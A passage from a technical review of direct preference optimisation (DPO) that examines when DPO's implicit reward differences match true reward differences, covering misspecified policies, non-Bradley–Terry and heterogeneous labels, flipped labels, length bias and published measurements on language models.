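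$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[\delta(y,y')^2\big],$$

where the second gradient treats the distribution of the pairs as fixed. RLHF therefore corrects the same errors as a squared-error version of DPO, but weights them by how often the current policy produces each pair. In the example with two good answers, RLHF ends with large errors on pairs that its policy almost never produces.

This suggests that DPO could approach RLHF by drawing new pairs from the current policy. With the policy-guided sampler from Shi and colleagues' earlier work, the gradient of online DPO approximates that of the penalised objective. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and no difference error exceeds $D$, the relative deviation in the weight on each pair is at most

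$$\frac{D}{6\sqrt{3}\,\sigma'(R+D)}.$$

This is about 5% when $R=1$ and $D=0.1$, but about 1,450% when $R=4$ and $D=1$. Training can make $D$ small if the policy class can express the true reward. Otherwise, some error always remains, and the approximation may stay poor.

Online sampling does not help in the example with two good answers. Shi and colleagues set the rewards to 12, 12 and 0 and beta to 1, and restricted $a$ to between −2 and 2. In their numerical solution, online DPO with the policy-guided sampler reached the same policy as ordinary DPO. Whenever the policy starts to favour one good answer, the evenly split labels between the two pull it back. RLHF moves $a$ to the limit, which reduces the bad answer's probability from 33% to 12%.

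Changing the rewards to 24, 12 and 0 gives a different result. Ordinary DPO on uniformly drawn pairs gives the best answer a probability of 59%. Online DPO, which draws both answers from the current policy, moves to the limit and gives it 87%. When the reward model has the same restriction as the policy, RLHF stops at the same point as ordinary DPO, so online DPO does better than both. Drawing pairs from the current policy helps here because it gives more weight to comparisons that favour the best answer, although the policy still cannot express the true reward.

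Shi and colleagues also tested these cases with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using an existing reward model to provide the true rewards. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and restricted the learned reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF outperformed online DPO when only the policy was restricted. Online DPO outperformed RLHF when the reward model was restricted, whether or not the policy was too.

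These results agree with the theory, but the runs labelled RLHF minimised a squared loss like REBEL's on the policy's own answers instead of using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which was less stable. Freezing layers also changes how a model trains, so limits on what the model can express may not explain the whole effect.

### When the true reward is sparse

A policy can need more data than a reward model even when both classes contain the right solution. The reason is that a language model chooses an answer one token at a time, while a reward model can score the finished text. For each possible next token, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by $e^{q/\beta}$ and rescales, where

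$$q = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{continuations}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

The average is over complete answers that start with the text so far, followed by that token. The policy therefore has to represent what is likely to follow each token, which can be complicated even when the reward is simple. Shi and colleagues argue that this makes a policy more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size.

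A constructed task with two-token answers shows the statistical cost. The direct reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of the token's $d$ features. But the first token also affects the features of the complete answer, and through them the second part of the reward. A reward model receives the complete answer's features as input, so it only has to learn the $k$ non-zero weights for the first token. The policy has to account for the expected later reward when it chooses the first token, and that reward can depend on all $d$ features.

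With $n$ comparisons, a reward model that penalises non-zero weights has a mean squared difference error on the data of at most order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}},$$

while Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $d/n$ for DPO. For $d=10{,}000$, $k=5$ and $n=100{,}000$, these expressions are 0.02 and 0.1, ignoring constants.

DPO's bound falls faster as the dataset grows, so beyond about 2.2 million comparisons the two bounds no longer separate RLHF from DPO in this example. For the policy's shortfall in the penalised objective, the corresponding rates are $(k\log d/n)^{1/4}$ for RLHF and $d/n$ for DPO, multiplied by factors that depend on the data. If those factors are 1, the separation ends at about 60,000 comparisons.

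The lower bound also assumes that the weights for the expected later reward are unknown. In the constructed task, someone who knew the features and the reference policy could calculate these weights and penalise only departures from them. DPO could then exploit the sparsity too. For a real language model, this calculation would require averaging over all continuations of every partial answer.

Using GPT-2-large, Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 labelled pairs, with one set of labels for safety and another for overall quality. On both sets, the reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the number of pairs fell. This is consistent with the theory, although they did not establish that the true rewards were sparse.

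## Labels that do not follow the Bradley–Terry model

DPO converts label odds into reward differences, which works only if some set of rewards could have produced those odds. If none could, even a tabular policy with unlimited labels on every pair cannot fit all the odds. DPO then converges to the policy that correctly predicts each answer's average win rate, and the reward differences it learns depend on which answers the sampler draws.

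### A test on three answers

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the label probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the probability for A against C. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) gives the formula:

$$p_{AC} = \frac{p_{AB}\,p_{BC}}{1 + 2p_{AB}\,p_{BC} - (p_{AB}+p_{BC})}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A must beat C 90% of the time, because odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1. If A beats C only 75% of the time, raters still rank the answers consistently, but no set of rewards reproduces all three probabilities.

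Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state the condition in log-odds. Let $f(y,y')$ be the log-odds that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model if and only if

$$f(A,B) + f(B,C) + f(C,A) = 0$$

for essentially every three answers to a prompt. In the example, the sum is $\log 3$, or 1.10.

### DPO matches average win rates

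Suppose that the sampler draws the two answers in a pair independently, choosing answer $y$ with probability $\mu(y)$. Write $P(y,y')$ for the probability that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$. The derivative of the population loss with respect to the implicit reward of $y$ is

$$\mu(y)\sum_{y'} \mu(y')\big[\sigma(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')) - P(y,y')\big].$$

A tabular policy can adjust every implicit reward difference freely, so this derivative is zero for every answer at the minimum:

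$$\sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,\sigma(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')) \;=\; \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,P(y,y').$$

The left side is the win rate that the policy predicts for $y$ against sampled opponents, and the right side is the observed win rate. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* and show that it has a unique solution.

With two answers, the condition makes the implicit reward difference equal to the log-odds of the labels. With three or more, it constrains only averages over pairs, so errors on different pairs can cancel. The number of times each pair is compared also affected the limit when the policy was too restricted, but here it affects the limit even when the policy is unrestricted.

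Chen, He and colleagues prove that the limit is the same for every sampler if and only if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. A sampler that draws two particular answers almost exclusively pushes their implicit reward difference towards their log-odds. If the limit were the same for every sampler, it would therefore have to match the log-odds of every pair exactly.

Circular preferences show how large the effect can be. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The table gives the limit when the sampler draws all three answers equally often, and when it draws one of them 60% of the time and the other two 20% each.

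| Sampler | A minus B | B minus C | C minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly A | 0.33 | −0.65 | 0.33 |
| Mostly B | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.65 |
| Mostly C | −0.65 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Log-odds of the labels | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Frequent comparisons with C raise B's win rate and lower A's. DPO then learns a reward for B that is 0.65 higher than A's, although raters prefer A to B 70% of the time. Any of the three answers can rank first, depending on the sampler.

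With equal sampling, the lowest possible DPO loss is 0.055 above the entropy of the labels. Wills and colleagues prove that this excess is at most 1/24 of the average squared triangle sum, which gives a bound of 0.060 here. They also prove a positive lower bound when all the probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1, so a larger network cannot remove the excess. Measuring the triangle sum would require repeated labels on all three pairs, and Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator to future work.

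Online training adds another problem because the sampler changes with the policy. Chen, He and colleagues analyse circular preferences when each round draws its pairs from the current policy. With three answers, a uniform reference policy and 70% win rates, their condition implies that the uniform policy is unstable if beta is below about 0.46. At a beta of 0.1, each round multiplies a small departure from the uniform policy by about 4.6 and rotates the advantage among the answers. They prove that training converges if beta is large enough and the sampler still draws some answers from a fixed distribution. With Bradley–Terry labels and a fixed reference policy, every round would have the same optimum.

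### Raters who disagree with each other

Labels can break the Bradley–Terry model even if every rater follows it. Suppose that A is better by 1 for 70% of raters, and B is better by 4 for the other 30%. A's share of wins is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-4) = 0.7\times 0.731 + 0.3\times 0.018 = 0.517.$$

DPO therefore converges to a reward difference of $\log(0.517/0.483)$, or 0.07 in A's favour. The average reward difference is $0.7\times 1 - 0.3\times 4 = -0.5$, which favours B. With beta at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, DPO's policy gives A a probability of 0.665, while the optimal policy for the average reward gives it 0.007.

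The reversal happens because the logistic function is nearly flat at large differences. If B were better by 40 for the second group, the average difference would be −11.3, but A would still win 51.2% of comparisons.

DPO does not follow the majority of raters either. If the first group made up 65% of raters, A would win only 48.1% of comparisons, and DPO would favour B by 0.07. Disagreement also distorts the size of the learned reward difference when everyone prefers the same answer. If half the raters have a reward difference of 1 and half have a difference of 5, the average is 3, but DPO learns 1.83.

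With three or more answers, disagreement can also make the limit depend on the sampler. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of such models. The mixture's preferences can be circular even when each individual's are transitive, as *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) notes. For example, suppose three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each giving its first, second and third choices rewards of 4, 2 and 0. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 59% of the time.

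### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is not an input to the model, such as who the rater is, which instructions they followed and random lapses in judgement. They prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on uniformly drawn pairs ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to another answer. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO and to cases where the other answer is not drawn uniformly.

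By the win-rate condition, the answer with the higher observed win rate must have the higher implicit reward, because an answer's predicted win rate rises with its implicit reward. This proof establishes only the order of the rewards. It also requires every answer to be compared against the same distribution of other answers, since an answer compared only with weak ones can win often without being good.

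Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a small change in sampling reverses the order. Two equal groups score three answers as follows.

| Answer | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The sampler draws the first two answers equally often. Increasing the third answer's share from 2% to 4% makes DPO rank the first answer above the second instead of below it, while the average rewards stay the same. Such a small change can reverse the ranking because raters choose the second answer over the first only 50.2% of the time.

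To see how often this could matter, they estimated rewards for the options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and calculated Borda counts. Changing the sampler could alter the ranking in 306 questions and the top choice in 136. These figures come from fitted rewards, not DPO training, but they suggest that the effect also occurs outside artificial cases.

Borda count can also favour an answer that few people like best. In another of their examples, one third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary's average reward is 0.33 below the others', but solving the win-rate condition with uniform sampling gives it a reward 0.013 above theirs.

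### What the true difference could mean

In the two-group example, the difference error is −0.57 if we take the true difference to be the average reward difference, and zero if we take it to be the log-odds of the whole population's labels.

Shirali and colleagues defend the average reward. Labels determine each group's rewards only up to a constant, so a rule for combining the groups' rewards should rank answers the same way whatever the constants are. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums do this. Choosing the answer that is best for the worst-off group does not, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off. Weighting each person equally then gives the average.

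The average also reflects how strongly people need something. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so most labels count against this information, even though it matters greatly to the students who need it.

However, the same feature gives a minority with extreme preferences great influence, which Shirali and colleagues warn could be dangerous. A Bradley–Terry difference of 4 means that raters in the group choose B 98% of the time, but they might do so either because they care a great deal or because they judge consistently. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of weights is a social question and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

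Majority preference doesn't require comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences. In the example it favours A, which 70% of raters prefer. But a majority gives only the sign of the reward difference, so there is no true size for the implicit difference to match. Majorities can also be circular, with most raters preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

A third view is that no single reward represents the population. The goal is then to learn the preference probabilities, and the difference error is undefined. The goal of one such method, Nash learning from human feedback, is to find the policy with the best worst-case win rate. In the circular example, that policy gives each answer a probability of one third.

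Siththaranjan and colleagues instead keep scores but learn a distribution of scores for each response. They tested this on reward models trained on a mixture of labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. An ordinary model scored the harmful response higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to elicit harmful responses. Using a score near the bottom of each response's distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness labels fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

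### What information about raters can recover

Anonymous labels do not determine the average reward difference. A's 51.7% share could also come from a population in which everyone has a difference of 0.07, and no number of separate anonymous labels can distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even the order of average rewards cannot always be recovered from such data. They also show that, under mild conditions, the learned order is correct if the variation around each answer's average is independent and has the same distribution for every answer.

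Two labels from the same rater give information about how much raters differ that a single label does not. In the two-group population, the chance that a rater chooses A on two independent occasions is 37.4%, compared with 26.7% if every rater has the same reward difference. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate the variance of reward differences across raters, then correct DPO's predicted label probability for that variance. In their simulation, the correction moved the policy towards the optimum for the average reward.

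The correction is approximate and works best when disagreements are small. In the two-group example, the exact variance is 5.25, and using it would change the learned difference from 0.07 to −0.23, which at least has the right sign. But the formula for estimating the variance from paired labels gives only about 1.7. Using that estimate changes the learned difference to 0.12, which is further from the average than the uncorrected 0.07.

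DPO can recover the average reward difference exactly if every type of rater labels each pair. Suppose there are $k$ equally common types, each following the Bradley–Terry model. The odds that all choose A, relative to all choosing B, are the product of the individual odds, so their logarithm is $k$ times the average reward difference. Shirali and colleagues therefore keep only unanimous pairs and multiply the implicit difference by $k$ inside the DPO loss.

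Unanimous labels can be very rare. For example, a panel of seven raters from the first group and three from the second represents the 70–30 population. The log-odds of a unanimous choice are $7-12=-5$, and dividing by ten gives the correct −0.5, but only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every loss of this direct kind that recovers the optimal policy must discard the pairs on which raters disagree.

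They tested the unanimous-label loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on labels from three simulated types of labeler, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Ordinary DPO agreed with the average reward on about 67.4% of test pairs, and the new loss on 71.7%. They redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

Training a separate reward model for each group avoids discarding data. In the example, the two models would learn differences of 1 and −4, whose weighted average is −0.5. Ordinary DPO could then recover this average from new labels in which A is preferred with probability $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 37.8%. This approach requires knowing each rater's group and having enough labels from each group.

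### An unknown link between rewards and labels

Raters may share one reward $r$ but prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\Phi(r(y)-r(y'))$, where the link $\Phi$ is an increasing function other than the logistic. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, reward differences of 1 and 2 produce log-odds of 1.67 and 3.76. For three answers with rewards spaced 1 apart, the log-odds of the two adjacent pairs add up to 3.34, while those of the outer pair are 3.76, so the sizes of the reward differences that DPO learns depend on the sampler. Their order is still correct, because a better answer has a higher win rate against every opponent.

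*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) learns the policy without assuming a particular link. One version of the method finds the best-fitting increasing link for each candidate policy, then chooses the policy with the highest likelihood. If the policy class contains the optimal policy and the data are sufficiently varied, the rewards can be recovered up to an additive constant for each prompt and one positive factor shared by all prompts. This determines the ratios of reward differences but not their sizes.

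Comparing two answers shows only which is better. A third answer adds information because the reward difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. If A beats B as often as B beats C, those two differences are equal under any strictly increasing link function, so the difference between A and C is twice as large as either. Unequal win rates require more comparisons. Kallus proves that the ratios of reward differences are identifiable if the data contain linked comparisons across the whole range of differences, including very small steps, because only a linear rescaling preserves all these sums.

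Kallus's method can still find the optimal policy without the missing factor, because it fixes the KL divergence from the reference policy instead of beta. Recovering the reward differences themselves requires the correct link function or at least one difference of known size. The convergence theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it does not apply when the set of prompts and answers is finite, because it requires the learned differences to vary continuously.

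All labels must also share the same link. The method can therefore correct for an unusual pattern of random choices, but not for the two groups above, whose average reward is higher for B while most labels favour A.

### Randomly flipped labels

Flipped labels are a special case in which the link may be known. If each label is reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, an answer that should win a share $p$ of comparisons wins

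$$p' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

DPO then learns the log-odds of $p'$ for an isolated pair. Besides keeping this value finite, flips shrink every non-zero difference.

| True difference | Learned with 2% flipped | Learned with 10% flipped | Learned with 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 2.66 | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| 6 | 3.78 | 2.18 | 1.38 |

Large reward differences shrink the most, so multiplying every difference by the same factor cannot restore them all. The uneven shrinkage also violates the triangle condition, so the limit depends on the sampler when there are three or more answers.

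*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposes a loss that removes the effect of random flips on average. The form of such a loss follows from requiring its expected value to equal the loss on the clean label. With $b$ as the implicit difference in favour of the recorded winner, this gives

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(b) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-b)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This method gives the second term a negative weight, which increases the learned difference, whereas label smoothing gives both terms a positive weight. With unlimited labels and the correct flip rate, the loss's minimum is again at the true difference. In the paper's experiments, the method was more robust to noisy labels than ordinary DPO on film-review sentiment and on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers.

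With the correction, reaching a given precision takes more labels than it would with clean data, about 1.7 times as many for a true difference of 1 and a flip rate of 10%. Like the ordinary DPO loss, the corrected loss has no finite optimum for an isolated pair with a single label, and it even falls towards minus infinity as $b$ grows.

Overestimating the flip rate can cause the same failure even with unlimited data. If the true difference is 3 and 10% of labels are flipped, the better answer wins 86.2% of comparisons. Correcting for a flip rate of 15% would imply a win rate of 101.7% without flips, which no finite difference can match. We can't determine the flip rate from the labels on one pair, since a win rate of 68.5% fits both a difference of 1 with 10% of labels flipped and a difference of 0.78 with none. We could estimate it from raters' error rate on pairs with a known correct label,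 provided that they make mistakes equally often on the other pairs.

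## What has been measured in trained language models

Most experiments on trained language models check only the sign of the implicit reward difference, meaning whether the answer raters preferred has the higher implicit reward. A few report a correlation. None of the experiments below reports the difference error, so the evidence on whether the differences have the right size is indirect.

### Accuracy on held-out labels

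Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model, a language model with an added linear layer that outputs a score. They trained both on the same data, starting from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They treated held-out labels as the truth; people supplied the labels in some datasets and GPT-4 in others. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the labelled winner scores higher, so it tests only the sign of the reward difference.

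Each training run used one of three datasets: conversations from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF (conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness) or UltraFeedback. The tests used held-out pairs from the same dataset and pairs from five other datasets. The table shows the published accuracies averaged over the three models.

| Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
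|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

On familiar data, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of comparisons, so neither was consistently better. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

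With Gemma-2B, however, the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit model in 4 of the 15 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, by at most 1.3 points. On RewardBench, a collection of difficult test pairs, the implicit reward averaged 60.1% accuracy after training on Arena, compared with 56.3% for the explicit model. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model was more accurate, at 69.4% compared with 63.8%.

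These datasets differ in both prompts and answers, so Lin and colleagues also changed each separately, using Gemma-2B. To change the answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated new answers with two versions of Llama-3-8B, and had GPT-4 label them. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one under both changes.

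Even the true reward would not match 100% of held-out labels, because the labels are partly random. If raters chose the truly better answer 75% of the time on every pair, the true reward would score 75%. This noise would also halve any accuracy gap between two reward models, so the average gap of 2.8 points on unfamiliar datasets would mean that the implicit reward difference had the wrong sign on an extra 5.6% of pairs.

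### Reliance on surface tokens

The two kinds of reward can share a starting model, a dataset and a loss, so it is not obvious why one should generalise better. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue against one proposed explanation, that DPO has the harder task because the same model must learn both to recognise good answers and to produce them.

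The implicit reward measures how much more probable an answer is under the trained policy than under the reference policy, so a correct answer can have a high implicit reward and still be very improbable. A policy can provably score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\kappa$ while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most $e^{\kappa/\beta}$. With a margin of 0.5 and beta at 0.1, this factor is about 148. If the reference policy gives a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy can rank all correct answers above all incorrect ones and succeed less than once in six million attempts.

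They confirmed this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a graph that visit every point exactly once. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, Pythia-1B's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. The same policy generated no correct routes.

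Their own explanation is that the implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens in an answer. To isolate the effect, they hold fixed the hidden representations, the internal vectors that the network computes from a text. An explicit reward is then the inner product of a trained vector with the representation $h(x,y)$ of the prompt and answer. One small gradient step on a labelled pair changes the explicit reward of another answer $\bar y$ to prompt $\bar x$ by

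$$\eta\, g\,\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\; h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. The new answer's reward rises if its representation is closer to the winner's than to the loser's. The two answers need not share any words, provided that the representations capture their meaning.

The implicit reward behaves differently, which is easiest to see when every answer is a single token. Each token has its own output vector, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of the inner product of this vector with the prompt's representation. A DPO step on a labelled pair changes only the winner's and the loser's output vectors, because the normalising factor cancels in the difference. If two tokens never appear in the training data, their output vectors don't change, and the implicit difference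 between them stays at zero. C's parameter stayed fixed for the same reason in the tabular example where raters compared only A and B.

Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens is exactly 50% throughout training, with ties counted as half correct. The error in the learned reward difference on such a pair therefore still equals the full true difference, even as the training loss goes to zero. An explicit reward model can rank the same pairs correctly if its representations separate good answers from bad ones.

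With longer answers, training on a preferred answer can lower the implicit reward of its paraphrase when it should raise it. Two tokens with similar meanings are often plausible in the same place, so raising the probability of one tends to lower that of the other.

A controlled test produced this reversal using prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers expressing agreement, which were always the winners, and four expressing disagreement. They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on paraphrases of the eight answers. Both kinds of reward ranked all the original answers correctly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still made no errors, while the implicit reward was right only 1.9% of the time on new prompts. The implicit difference therefore nearly always had the wrong sign, which is worse than the theorem's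 prediction for unseen tokens.

The effect is weaker on ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French and Spanish. Explicit reward models were generally more accurate than implicit ones on both the original and the rewritten answers. On mathematics and code, which were new domains for these models, the implicit ones did as well or better.

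These findings partly agree with those of Lin and colleagues, whose explicit reward models also did better on familiar data after training on UltraFeedback, but the results for new domains agree less well. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the Gemma-2B model that Lin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback scored 71.7% with the implicit reward and 83.0% with the explicit one. After training on Arena, the scores were 73.6% and 62.0%. Because the results changed so much with the training set, this one small model is weak evidence about domain shifts in general.

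Razin and colleagues also report the average size of the reward differences, divided by the standard deviation of each model's own rewards, and find that it is larger for explicit reward models. Multiplying every implicit reward by ten would leave this measure unchanged, so it cannot show whether the differences have the right size.

### Ranking by probability and ranking by implicit reward

The accuracies above compare implicit rewards. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found ranking accuracies below 60%, but they compared the policy's probabilities, which depend on the reference policy as well as on the implicit rewards.

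The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the reference policy's log-probability margins are normally distributed around zero, with the standard deviation of about 47 that Yang and colleagues measured. If beta is 0.1 and DPO has learned an implicit reward difference of exactly 1 in the right direction on every pair, the implicit reward ranks every pair correctly, but the policy gives the better answer the higher probability on only 58% of pairs.

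If the reference policy already ranks most pairs correctly, the trained policy can still rank them correctly even when DPO learns implicit reward differences with the wrong sign, as long as those differences are small relative to the reference margins.

### An R² of 0.97 with known utilities

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* reports a much closer match, with a linear relationship (R² of 0.97) between the implicit reward and known scores, which it calls utilities. The way the labels were made does not support the paper's interpretation that this result confirms DPO recovers the utilities up to a constant for each prompt.

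The utilities come from a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored worked solutions to 450 mathematics problems for correctness, efficiency and coherence. The scores lie between 0 and 1. For each problem, a base model wrote eight solutions, each using a different strategy. The first stage of training paired the best solution with each of the other seven. A second stage used further pairs from a pool that also included corrected versions of weak solutions.

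The solution with the higher utility wins every training pair, but the proof that DPO recovers the utilities requires random labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The average utility gap in a training pair was 0.228, at which the better solution should win only 55.7% of the time under that model. Even at the largest possible gap, 1, the worse solution would win 27% of the time. Because the worse solution never wins in the training data, the comparisons on a problem never form a strongly connected graph, and the DPO loss has no finite minimum.

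The first stage also provides no information about how the seven losing solutions differ. With a tabular policy, gradient descent would give all seven the same implicit reward, whether their utility was 0.1 or 0.7. Any finer agreement with the utilities must come from the second stage or from how a language model generalises between similar solutions.

The experiment also tests only correlation, not the size of the implicit rewards. The fitted line can have any slope, so implicit rewards five times too large would produce the same R². The text does not specify which model the fit used, how many solutions it included, whether training had used them, or whether the fit allowed each problem its own constant.

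The judge's inconsistency suggests that the fit did not use single scores of new solutions. When the judge scored 200 solutions five times each, repeated scores of the same solution had a standard deviation of 0.087. An implicit reward can't predict this random variation for solutions outside its training data, which would limit R² to about 0.88 if the utilities have a standard deviation of 0.25. In the second training stage, utilities ran from 0.05 to 0.88, and even the widest possible spread over this range would give a limit of 0.96. An R² of 0.97 is more plausible if the plot shows training solutions or averages, or if the original scoring was more consistent than the repeated scoring.

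In the same paper, DeepSeek-R1 8B, trained on all the data, had a "win rate" of 58.9% on held-out preference comparisons. The paper doesn't define this rate precisely. If it is the share of pairs that the implicit reward orders correctly, it is far too low for the R² on new solutions to be 0.97. An R² that high would imply a rate of about 94% if rewards and utilities were jointly normal.

### Answer length

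Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found a length bias that appears only outside the training data. They trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on Reddit summaries. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in HH-RLHF and 37.9 versus 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. The trained policies wrote answers about twice as long.

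They then regressed the implicit reward on answer length. For answers that the trained policy had generated, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward. For answers in the preference data, there was little or no relationship, so a check on held-out pairs from the same dataset would not have revealed the problem.

Sampling may account for part of the contrast. When a policy generates an answer, each token is on average more probable under that policy than under the reference policy, so the log-ratio, and with it the implicit reward, tends to grow with the answer's length. Answers in the preference data come from other sources and do not show this tendency. An optimal policy's implicit reward differences equal the true ones, so it would not overrate long answers.

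This regression has no true reward to compare with, so it does not prove that the length effect is an error, since longer answers might really be better. Quality judgements suggest that it is an error. On HH-RLHF, standard DPO reached its highest GPT-4 win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, and further training only increased the length and the KL divergence. A version with a length penalty kept improving, and after two epochs it had a higher win rate with answers almost half as long, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

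The penalised version adds $\alpha$ times the length difference between the preferred and rejected answers to the implicit reward difference inside the loss. At the optimum, the policy's implicit reward is then the true reward minus $\alpha$ times the length, up to a constant, so recovering the true differences requires adding $\alpha$ times the length difference back. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, this correction is 1 for an answer that is 100 tokens longer. The penalty made the policies less verbose, but their implicit rewards still depended strongly on length when Park and colleagues scored the policies' own answers.

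### Choosing training data with the implicit reward

An inaccurate implicit reward can still be useful for making new training data, though in a test with Gemma-2B it helped less than a separate, explicit reward model trained on the same labels. Lin and colleagues first trained the model with ordinary DPO, after which its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 10.1%. They then ran two more rounds of DPO. In each round, the current policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest rewards became the new training pair. The win rate rose to 11.1% with the implicit reward and to 13.9% with the explicit one.

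Picking the best and worst of eight answers uses only their order. The pairs would be the same if every implicit reward difference were ten times too large, so success here is evidence that the differences have the right sign, mainly for pairs that are far apart in reward.

Selecting existing pairs by the gap between two rewards provides even weaker evidence that the implicit differences are accurate. Huang, Wu and colleagues' method selects pairs on which the language model has not yet learned a reward model's preference, so it works best when the language model's differences are wrong in a recognisable way. The higher win rates that followed show only that the gap identifies useful pairs.

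### A direct test of the difference error

The label-flipping experiment by Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane is the closest existing measurement of the size of DPO's learned reward differences. But it used the same flip rate for every pair, so it could not show whether DPO learns larger differences for pairs whose true differences are larger. A direct test needs true rewards that vary between answers.

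An existing reward model can supply the true rewards. Its scores count as true by definition, even where they differ from human judgement. A program can then draw as many preference labels as the test requires, choosing the first response in a pair with probability $\sigma(a)$, where $a$ is its true reward minus the second's. Shi, Zhou and Du labelled the pairs in their sampler experiments this way, but did not report the error in the learned reward differences. Rescaling the scores first, so that most differences lie between about −2 and 2, keeps them small enough to estimate from 100 labels.

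Four training runs on the same pairs would separate the possible causes of error.

| Labels in training | Main sources of error on the training pairs |
|---|---|
| Exact probabilities in the loss | Incomplete optimisation or a restricted policy |
| 100 random labels per pair | The same, plus sampling noise |
| One random label per pair | The same, plus reliance on similar pairs for the size |
| Higher reward always wins | The same reliance, plus growth without a limit |

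In the second run, sampling noise on an isolated pair has a standard error of 0.2 to 0.3 over this range, so an error of 0.8 would need another explanation. Comparing DPO with an explicit reward model trained on the same labels would show how much of the remaining error is specific to DPO.

A test of generalisation needs pairs with at least one new answer. If training compares A with B and B with C, the error on the pair A and C is the sum of the errors on those two pairs, so measuring it adds no information. The test pairs should include new answers to the training prompts, answers to new prompts, paraphrases, and answers written by the trained policy. The reward model scores all of these answers, so the difference error can be computed for every pair.

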